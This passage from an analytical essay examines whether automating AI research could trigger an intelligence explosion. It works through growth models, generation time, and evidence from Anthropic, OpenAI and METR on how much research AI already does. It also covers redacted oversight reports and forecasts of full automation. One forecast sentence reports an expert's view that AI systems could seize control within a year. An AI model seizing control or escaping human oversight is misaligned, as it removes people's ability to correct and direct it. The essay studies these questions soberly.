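The case for a *k* far above 1 is that AI systems can use their gains to give themselves the equivalent of faster neurons. People have never been able to improve their own brains this way, despite the large gains from agriculture, science and computers. Yudkowsky also argued from evolution that if intelligence required exponentially growing effort, going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken ten times as long as the previous comparable step, and it did not. In a footnote, he calls this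 version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".

The logarithmic argument fits the history of AI poorly. If research paid off only logarithmically, exponential growth in research effort would have raised efficiency by the same amount each year. Instead, efficiency has multiplied year after year. By this measure, past returns were better than logarithmic, but that doesn't show they were above the threshold. The weakness of the economic analogy is that it describes a world in which the supply of researchers grew slowly and no discovery could double it overnight. Under the argument for an explosion, both conditions would change.

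### The parameter *r*

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, puts the return in a form that researchers can estimate from historical data. Its parameter *r* is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort spent on it so far doubles. A software doubling means that the same chips do twice as much cognitive work, whether because each AI system needs half the compute or because it has become correspondingly more capable. (Ord and Burtsev use the letter *r* for other quantities.)

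A toy example shows why 1 is the threshold. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes 50% longer than the last, even though the number of researchers keeps doubling.

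If each doubling instead needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the second doubling takes three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half. The third takes just over a month. Ideas are still getting harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Each doubling takes 75% as long as the last, so infinitely many would fit into eight months. The dividing line between speeding up and slowing down is where each doubling needs twice as many papers as the last, because the doubled workforce then exactly offsets the added difficulty. In the first case *r* is about 0.6, and in the second it is about 1.7.

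Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 3 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 19 days, 12 days, 7.6 days and 4.8 days. If *r* is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress fizzles in this second case, but the five doublings still make AI software about 30 times better in under a year, at a time when AI can already do all the research. Forethought compares this, very roughly, with the recent yearly growth in the capacity of leading AI systems from software, better chips and higher spending combined. AI would therefore keep improving during a pause on new chips, even with *r* below 1.

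The model of Cunningham and colleagues has a closely related condition. They rearrange it to require that the product of three terms exceed 1: the return to research, which corresponds to *r*; the elasticity of research effort to AI capability; and the elasticity of capability to efficiency. In Forethought's toy example, the last two terms multiply to exactly 1, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers and research effort depends only on that number. The condition therefore reduces to *r* exceeding 1.

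In practice AI capability may add less than that, because human researchers and experimental compute also contribute to research, and better software doesn't automatically supply more of either. In the invented case with a direct effect of 0.5, and discoveries proportional to research effort, *r* is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, which is above Forethought's threshold. But the core loop's strength is 0.3, and 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so progress slows down. An estimate of *r* above 1 is therefore evidence for an explosion only to the extent that better software increases research effort in proportion. Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1.

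### Why the elasticities may not stay put

The elasticities can total more than 1 now and still fall below that later. The premise about fixed inputs in effect assumes that they stay high enough as efficiency rises, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that they may not.

The argument depends heavily on whether research inputs can replace one another. Better AI keeps helping if a laboratory can make up for a shortage of chips with cleverer experiments. But if every idea needs a test of a certain size and the number of chips is fixed, better AI eventually only adds to the ideas waiting to be tested. Data can also limit progress, as can human judgement if AI is poor at choosing research directions. In each case the effect of capability on discovery shrinks, and the total may fall below 1.

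AI that is better at some parts of research than others could cause a similar stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 10 times more efficient cuts total compute to 55% of the original, and making it 100 times more efficient cuts it to 50.5%. However much AI improves that process, overall efficiency never quite doubles. A process may also be close to its maximum efficiency. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, research can at most double its speed on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls on whatever AI hasn't improved.

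A stall may not be permanent, because researchers respond to it. Yudkowsky points out that the comparison with uranium fails here. The bricks in a pile don't try to push out a neutron-absorbing rod, whereas an intelligent agent will look for a way round an obstacle. An AI laboratory short of chips, for example, would presumably have its researchers work on smaller experiments. This makes any particular bottleneck less likely to hold, though there may not always be a way round it.

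A company can also buy more of the scarce input. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. When the condition includes this economic loop, its strength is added to that of the core loop. With the core loop at 0.6, as in the invented case, an economic loop of 0.5 would bring the total to 1.1. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't change that result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

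However, that simulation describes a different process from a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips. It requires spending money to build factories, power stations and data centres first, and Cunningham and colleagues leave the larger economic loops out of their calibration partly because those loops are slower.

The model has no separate term for checking whether changes work, but its results depend on that checking. *A* measures real efficiency, so an AI system that proposes twice as many changes but cannot tell which ones work may add almost nothing to *Ȧ*. AI is likely to help most where checking is easy, so an elasticity estimated from that kind of work will be too high for work that is harder to check, such as designing new architectures.

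The condition also doesn't require general capability, because the core loop needs only the narrow skills used to find better algorithms. Efficiency gains could accelerate for years while skill at most other work barely improved, for example because the laboratory lacked the data that work needed. If the first four premises are true, they would lead to an explosion in AI research, but this would be a route to AGI only if the premise about carry-over is also true.

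### Generation time

Meeting the condition doesn't determine how fast the process runs. Yudkowsky's account of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started up in Chicago in December 1942, shows how much the speed can vary. The reactor's *k* was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, which gave Fermi time to watch the instruments and shut it down after 28 minutes. The reaction was slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products, and without them *k* would have been below 1. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given the same *k* on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, more than a thousand times faster.

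In AI, the corresponding delay is the generation time, which is how long it takes to go round the improvement loop once. Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that it largely determines what kind of explosion is possible, and that researchers have neglected it. In continuous models such as that of Cunningham and colleagues, every tiny gain in efficiency speeds up research immediately. Actual gains arrive in steps, because a new model has to be designed, trained and deployed before it can contribute to the next.

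The steps matter most for whether capability can go to infinity at a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity. On a graph, the curve rises towards a vertical line at that date. In the common continuous models, where *Ȧ* is proportional to a power of *A*, any growth faster than exponential produces a singularity. If each step takes a fixed amount of time, no singularity is possible, because the system can complete only finitely many steps by any given date and each step adds a finite amount.

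Suppose each generation takes a year and squares the capability of the one before, starting from 2. Capability reaches 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 after four years. It doubles eight times in the fourth year, or about once every six and a half weeks, and the doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero. This growth is far faster than exponential, but capability is still finite at every date because each generation takes a year. A doubling time that shrinks towards zero is therefore not enough to show that a singularity is coming.

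Capability can reach infinity by some date only if infinitely many generations fit in before it. The generation time must therefore approach zero fast enough for the total time to be finite. Halving it each generation is fast enough, but shrinking it as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on is not. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps, and proves that a singularity occurs exactly when the generation times meet this condition and capability grows without bound.

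Easily meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other. Whether a singularity occurs depends much more on how fast the generation times shrink than on how much capability each generation adds. If the times shrink as 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of the generation, no singularity occurs even if every generation multiplies capability by an astronomical and growing factor. If they shrink slightly faster, as 1/*n*^1.01, a singularity occurs even if the *n*th generation adds only 1/*n* to capability.

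The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described the classic example in 1985. If AI systems do the research that doubles computer speed, each doubling makes them work twice as fast and halves the time to the next, which leads to a singularity. In a gentler version, the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes a fifth less time than the one before. The doublings then take 6 months, 4.8, 3.84 and so on, so infinitely many doublings finish within 6/(1 − 0.8) = 30 months.

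If no generation can take less than a month, the first nine doublings still take about 26 months, but capability then doubles once a month. At 30 months, when the singularity would have occurred without this limit, capability is about 8,000 times its starting level. It keeps growing about 4,000-fold a year until something else stops it, so most of the danger remains even though capability never becomes infinite.

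Ord thinks such a floor is very likely. The loops in AI development range from seconds, for redesigning an agent's scaffolding, through months, for a better pretraining method, to decades, for a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so they would soon run out of gains unless the slower loops advanced too. Forethought sees more room for shortening. If training became 30 times more efficient, for example, a company could make its training runs a third as long and still use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more powerful system. This answers the objection that training runs of several months must prevent an explosion, but it doesn't answer Ord's argument, because being able to halve a training run several times doesn't mean it can be halved forever.

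Growth that is faster than exponential but never singular therefore looks like the normal case for an intelligence explosion, although it doesn't occur in the power-law models and occurs only in a narrow range between exponential and singular growth in more general continuous models. Ord notes that Ray Kurzweil, the writer most associated with the word "singularity", also doubted that there would be a mathematical one, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

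Ord finds it plausible that progress would go through four phases. It starts as exponential growth at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the research, the time between generations falls towards what machines need, and growth is faster than exponential while that time is falling. Progress then settles into a new, much steeper exponential. Eventually it levels off, perhaps because it reaches the limits of the chips, the training data or the type of algorithm, any of which could be far below the limits of intelligence.

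All this makes an explosion hard to recognize while it is happening. Suppose some measure of AI capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Under the power-law models, this would point to a singularity, but if the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, there would never be one. An elasticity above 1 over the range observed so far is some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 is some evidence against it. Neither is conclusive, because the outcome depends on returns at levels nobody has reached. Ord suggests that governments consider requiring companies to report their generation times.

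The choice of measure can also mislead. As a system's accuracy on a fixed kind of task goes from 99% to 100%, its mean time between failures rises towards infinity. Ord warns that a popular measure of AI progress, the time horizon published by the evaluation organisation METR, behaves similarly. It tracks how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time the task takes a person. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in the test, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples. Likewise, unlimited algorithmic efficiency might leave AI mediocre at work whose results nobody can rate automatically.

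### Progress below the critical value

Burtsev's reproduction number, *R* = χ*a*/σ, divides the feedback that reaches the next system by the growing difficulty of research. It has the same structure as the condition of Cunningham and colleagues. In the invented case, the core loop supplies 0.3 and the growing difficulty is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so *R* is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. With the stronger loop, *R* is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. The two models were developed independently and give the same condition for when gains amplify.

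Burtsev adds a delay, τ, between an improvement and the faster research it produces. If *R* is above 1, more money and more researchers speed up the amplification, but only up to a rate of ln(*R*)/τ. With *R* at 1.2 and a delay of six months, a small lead in capability takes at least 1.9 years to double, however much the laboratory spends. To go faster, the laboratory has to shorten the delay or raise *R*. This agrees with Ord's emphasis on generation time and implies that a loop with *R* only slightly above 1 would amplify improvements slowly.

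Burtsev also simulated four levels of feedback to see how much feedback would change when AGI and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which greatly surpasses AGI, arrive. Capability runs from 0 today to 1, the most that the current approach to AI can achieve, with AGI at 0.5 and ASI at 0.8. Research gets steeply harder as capability rises, so a given effort achieves a quarter as much at the AGI level as it does today, and a twenty-fifth as much at the ASI level. Without any feedback, AGI arrives in 2050, a date Burtsev chose to match surveys of experts. The delay is half a year throughout, χ starts at 0.5 and rises with capability, and only *a* differs between the scenarios.

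| Scenario | *a* | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weakly above critical | 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

In the smooth scaling scenario, *R* never rises above about 0.2, so every gain produces a much smaller one in the next cycle. Feedback still brings AGI forward by 2.7 years and ASI by 22. A loop far too weak to sustain itself can still save a lot of time, because each gain speeds up all later work. In the next scenario, which is barely explosive, *R* peaks only slightly above 1 and drops back well before AGI, yet AGI arrives in about half the time it would take without feedback. The rapid transition is the only scenario in which a single burst of amplification carries the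 system past both AGI and ASI.

Feedback between laboratories can have a similar effect. Burtsev compared three groups of competitors. In the most open group, every laboratory was below the threshold on its own, and the group put in 20% less effort than the reference case. But improvements spread easily, and ASI followed AGI after 2.8 years. Rival blocs, which put in 20% more effort and shared less, reached AGI about nine months sooner but then took 4.5 years to reach ASI.

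Burtsev chose the values of *a*, χ and σ to produce different kinds of behaviour, and nobody has measured them, so none of these figures is a forecast. The 22 years saved in the smooth scaling scenario also depend heavily on the assumption that research becomes 25 times less productive on the way to ASI, which makes the last stretch extremely long. If productivity fell less, the saving would be smaller. But in this model any positive feedback brings ASI sooner, whether or not *R* ever reaches 1.

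## How much of AI research AI systems now do

The first premise of the argument, that AI systems can do all the work of AI research, was not yet true in late 2026. At Anthropic and OpenAI, AI systems write a large share of the code, run experiments and finish many short research tasks without help, but people still decide what to study. Most of the evidence comes from these two companies, which are measuring their own products. The main exception comes from the evaluation organisation METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before.

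### Code

By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic considers the 80% conservative, because its tracking has gaps and some of the remaining lines were not typed by a person either. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

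Writing code is not the same as doing research. Anthropic partly accepts this objection and says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in October 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. One reader replied that engineers are responsible for the quality of what they merge, so Redwood could be right only if that code had become much worse. Anthropic's staff disagree about the quality of Claude's code, but many think it was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026.

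Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how eight times as much code would affect research output. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding. In a standard economic model where more of one kind of work can partly make up for less of another, their total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If research instead needs code and other work in fixed proportions, output could only double even if coding took no time, and researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code. Since they merged eight times as much, either the proportions are not fixed or much of the extra code has little value. One commenter thought the extra code often had little value because teams can test more ideas than before without finding good ones any more often. Kwa offered the calculation as a personal opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

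The share of code that AI writes is weak evidence of whether it can do all of AI research, because people could still be designing every experiment even if AI wrote every line.

### Self-reported speed-ups

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, its best model at the time, compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

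Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* was more sceptical. It said that a real fourfold gain would be a reason to expect very powerful AI much sooner. The article asked Anthropic to define what it was measuring and to state what its leaders believed, and suggested that a third party should conduct such surveys.

People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Willison's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* describes a randomised trial in which METR had experienced programmers work on their own projects with and without AI tools. The programmers took 19% longer with the tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. The 19% figure is out of date because the agents of 2026 are far more capable. When METR tried to repeat the trial, developers held back some of the tasks they expected AI to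 help with most, so the new results probably understated the benefit. But there is no particular reason to think people have become better at estimating their own speed.

METR raised the same problem in its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field, citing a survey of its staff as evidence. METR replied that the survey was weak evidence because it had too few respondents, coarse answer options and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research well before fully automating it. It repeated this criticism in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took Anthropic's planned corrections into account.

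METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. Anthropic has used staff surveys both to argue that its models could not automate research and to show that they made researchers several times as productive. The two claims are compatible, but such surveys are weak evidence for either.

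### Research tasks completed without help

A more direct measure is how often AI agents finish the research tasks that people give them. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

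By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time had been less than the staff's. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. These figures show how heavily OpenAI relies on agents, but not how much useful work the agents do, because an agent can spend a whole day on a dead end.

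The success rates come from a November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Time the task would take a person | Completed unaided in March | Completed unaided in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve finished models to users.

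These figures are estimates. For September, OpenAI had an AI system judge whether each task had succeeded and how long it would have taken a person, and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. The figures also cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so 46% is not the share of OpenAI's research that AI does. If researchers mostly delegate work they expect the agents to manage, the rate on all research tasks would be lower. But researchers have been delegating harder work over time, so the rise since March may understate how much the agents have improved.

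Success on short tasks also doesn't guarantee success on a long project. An agent with a 46% chance of completing each of four consecutive tasks will complete all four unaided only about 4% of the time. Even at 79% per task, it would do so only 39% of the time. In practice, a researcher notices the failure, corrects it and lets the agent carry on. OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before its September report had needed at least one such intervention. Agents like these can save a lot of time, but they can still be far from able to run a laboratory.

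Anthropic reports a higher success rate than OpenAI, but on a looser measure. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on its most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one session, tens of thousands of training jobs had begun to crash after a routine upgrade, and Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. However, Claude also judged which sessions had succeeded, and the tasks differ from OpenAI's, so the two companies' rates can't be compared. According to another figure attributed to Anthropic, 26% of work was done with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March, but the size of this rise depends on what counts as high-level supervision.

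The capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the latest update on public models from the independent evaluator METR (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR had already found that Mythos Preview could handle software tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of its tests.

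### Choosing what to study

AI does best at research when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the speedups depend on how inefficient the starting code was and don't carry over to real training runs, but Mythos Preview's speedup is still far larger than the researcher's.

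OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. It sorted its agents' work into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Between January and August 2026 the agents' output grew in every phase, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of it. Output is a poor measure of who makes the decisions, though, because a decision to drop a project takes only a few words.

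Anthropic has tried to test models' research judgement. It collected 129 moments from work sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude that could see how the session turned out then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. To replace the researcher, a model would have to do well in both kinds of situation.

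In another experiment, Claude agents ran a whole research project on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between what the weak supervisor could achieve alone and what the strong model could do if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% with 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

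Anthropic has two replies to the objection that people still do the most important part of the research. First, it argues that ideas as important as the transformer are years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which it says Claude already does well. Second, it argues that research would speed up even if AI never learned to choose its own direction, because people could spend nearly all their time choosing directions while AI did the rest.

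Both replies are plausible as arguments for faster progress, but neither shows that AI could do without people. If choosing directions is 5% of the work and AI speeds up everything else without limit, research can go at most 20 times faster, and its pace will still depend on how quickly people choose directions. Anthropic says it has already run into such limits, because its engineers cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it and its staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue.

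### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the data covered unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to the models. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's AI for free, mostly to analyse the data.

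METR concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The published part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that this number had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1, which is barely an acceleration, to 2.9.

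The result depends partly on models the public has never used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no change of pace before or after, could explain the data from the public models alone. Including the unreleased models makes that explanation hard to defend, and it raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Including other developers' models lowered it to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for this gap. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make Anthropic's recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

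METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast as before, an 80% share means that AI has raised the pace by 80% of its old level. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same share means that AI has raised it by about a third. The published data don't show which figure is right, and the difference matters a great deal for forecasts.

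Benchmark scores can also start rising faster for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research, such as people inventing a new kind of model. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models explain less of METR's result than they might seem to, because the first ones came out in late 2024, during METR's comparison period.

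METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life" that suggested it might soon. This finding matters more for the first premise than the doubling does. The two are compatible, because progress can speed up without full automation.

Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations,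 so publishing it might not have settled the disagreement.

METR also disclosed that Anthropic called off a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of the METR team discussed a role at Anthropic during this period and turned down a job offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

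The estimate was higher than some well-informed outsiders had expected. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The sceptics may have been right that a fourfold gain in personal output was unrealistic, but they may still have underestimated how much AI was helping the company as a whole.

### What the companies gain

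AI companies have a reason to exaggerate how much of their research AI does, because a company that seems close to automating its research will look more valuable to investors and more exciting to recruits. But they may also have a reason to understate their progress, because a high figure can trigger their own safety rules and attract regulation.

Anthropic's safety policy is an example of this second pressure. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic reaches it when overall capabilities are improving, or the company expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

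According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the confidential version of the same report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from the confidential figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

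In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. An S-1 is partly a sales document, but a company can be sued for misleading investors in one, so the statement is harder to dismiss as hype.

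OpenAI's behaviour is mixed too. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that when the company published its September figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. OpenAI also published unflattering figures, such as the 25% success rate on code for serving models, and said that the overall pace of progress would probably not keep up with its measures of research activity. These disclosures count somewhat against the cynical view that warnings like Pachocki's advertise how powerful the product is.

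### Forecasts of full automation

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It describes a system that works under human supervision, so meeting this target would not necessarily mean ignition. OpenAI met its previous target, an AI research intern, on time by its own measurements. Jack Clark of Anthropic puts the chance of fully autonomous self-improvement by the end of 2028 at around 60%.

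Others expect it sooner. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly be doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. This extrapolation assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the first. OpenAI's success rates range from 25% to 79% depending on the work, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

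METR's report led several forecasters to shorten their timelines. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes new forecasts from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano now thinks AI systems could seize control within six to twelve months, and he wants a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Cotra calculates that, on a naive extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, which depends on whether diminishing returns and limited compute slow it.

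Many people remain sceptical of such dates. Experts in the surveys behind Burtsev's model put AGI at around 2050, though that is a higher bar than automated AI research. Anthropic describes a possible future in which the trend stalls because more compute and data don't produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Getting past that point might take a new idea as important as the transformer. Anthropic thinks this future is unlikely, since every capability it can measure has kept improving. Forecasts of full automation by 2028 would be more convincing if models began to match researchers' good decisions in Anthropic's own test of research judgement. Models now do better than those decisions only about one time in five.

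## Diminishing returns and the supply of computing power

A company that had automated AI research could run far more AI researchers than it could hire human ones. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the compute used to train a frontier model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. For progress to keep accelerating, the work of these copies has to more than offset diminishing returns without a matching increase in chips. Researchers have tried to measure how quickly returns diminish and how much progress depends on chips, but the data are poor. Some of their estimates imply explosive progress, and others imply that it would fizzle out.

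### How quickly ideas get harder to find

Research gets harder as a field matures. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) divided growth in areas such as crop yields and computer chips by the number of researchers working on them, and found that research productivity was falling almost everywhere. Doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

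Even so, the chip figures support the case for an explosion. Over those four decades density doubled about 20 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced around five doublings of density, an *r* of about 5. Forethought gives similar figures, about 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022 and about 7 for computing hardware in general, though both may be too high. If every doubling of density had also doubled the number of chip designers, progress would have accelerated.

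For software, the main estimates come from Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI. They compared how fast programs in a field became more efficient with how fast the research effort grew. In image recognition, efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. With the number of researchers as the measure of effort, this gives an *r* of 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought collects the central estimates for several fields:

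| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last row is Forethought's own rough calculation. The typical algorithm for large problems became 28% more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives 4. Forethought advises treating this estimate with particular caution.

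Eth and Davidson's Forethought report then adjusts for what these figures leave out. Better scaffolding and faster ways of running a model multiply the gains from better training, which might double *r*. New abilities, as opposed to cheaper versions of old ones, might double it again. The report's best guess is then that *r* is between 1 and 4. It lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips, because all the historical gains came while compute was growing. These adjustments are judgement calls, and the final range is wide enough to include both slowing and accelerating progress. Each doubling of software takes twice as long as the one before if *r* is 0.5, and about 70% as long if *r* is 2.

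The underlying data are also weak. Counting the researchers in one field misses ideas that come from other fields. The transformer, for example, relies on residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision. If academic research grows more slowly than research at AI companies, leaving it out overstates the growth of research effort and understates *r*.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used OpenAI's growth since late 2022 instead. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled. Compute accounted for about two-thirds of research spending, so they gave it two-thirds of the weight in their measure of research effort. That measure grew slightly faster than efficiency, which puts *r* just under 1.

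### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues combined figures like these into a test of whether the loop can already sustain itself. Three terms have to multiply to more than 1. Estimates exist for the return to research and for the elasticity of capability to efficiency, but nobody has measured the elasticity of research effort to capability, so they work out how large it would have to be:

1. **Return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency triples each year, according to a study of language models up to 2023. Staff numbers and the supply of chips also roughly triple. One growth rate divided by the other gives a return of 1.
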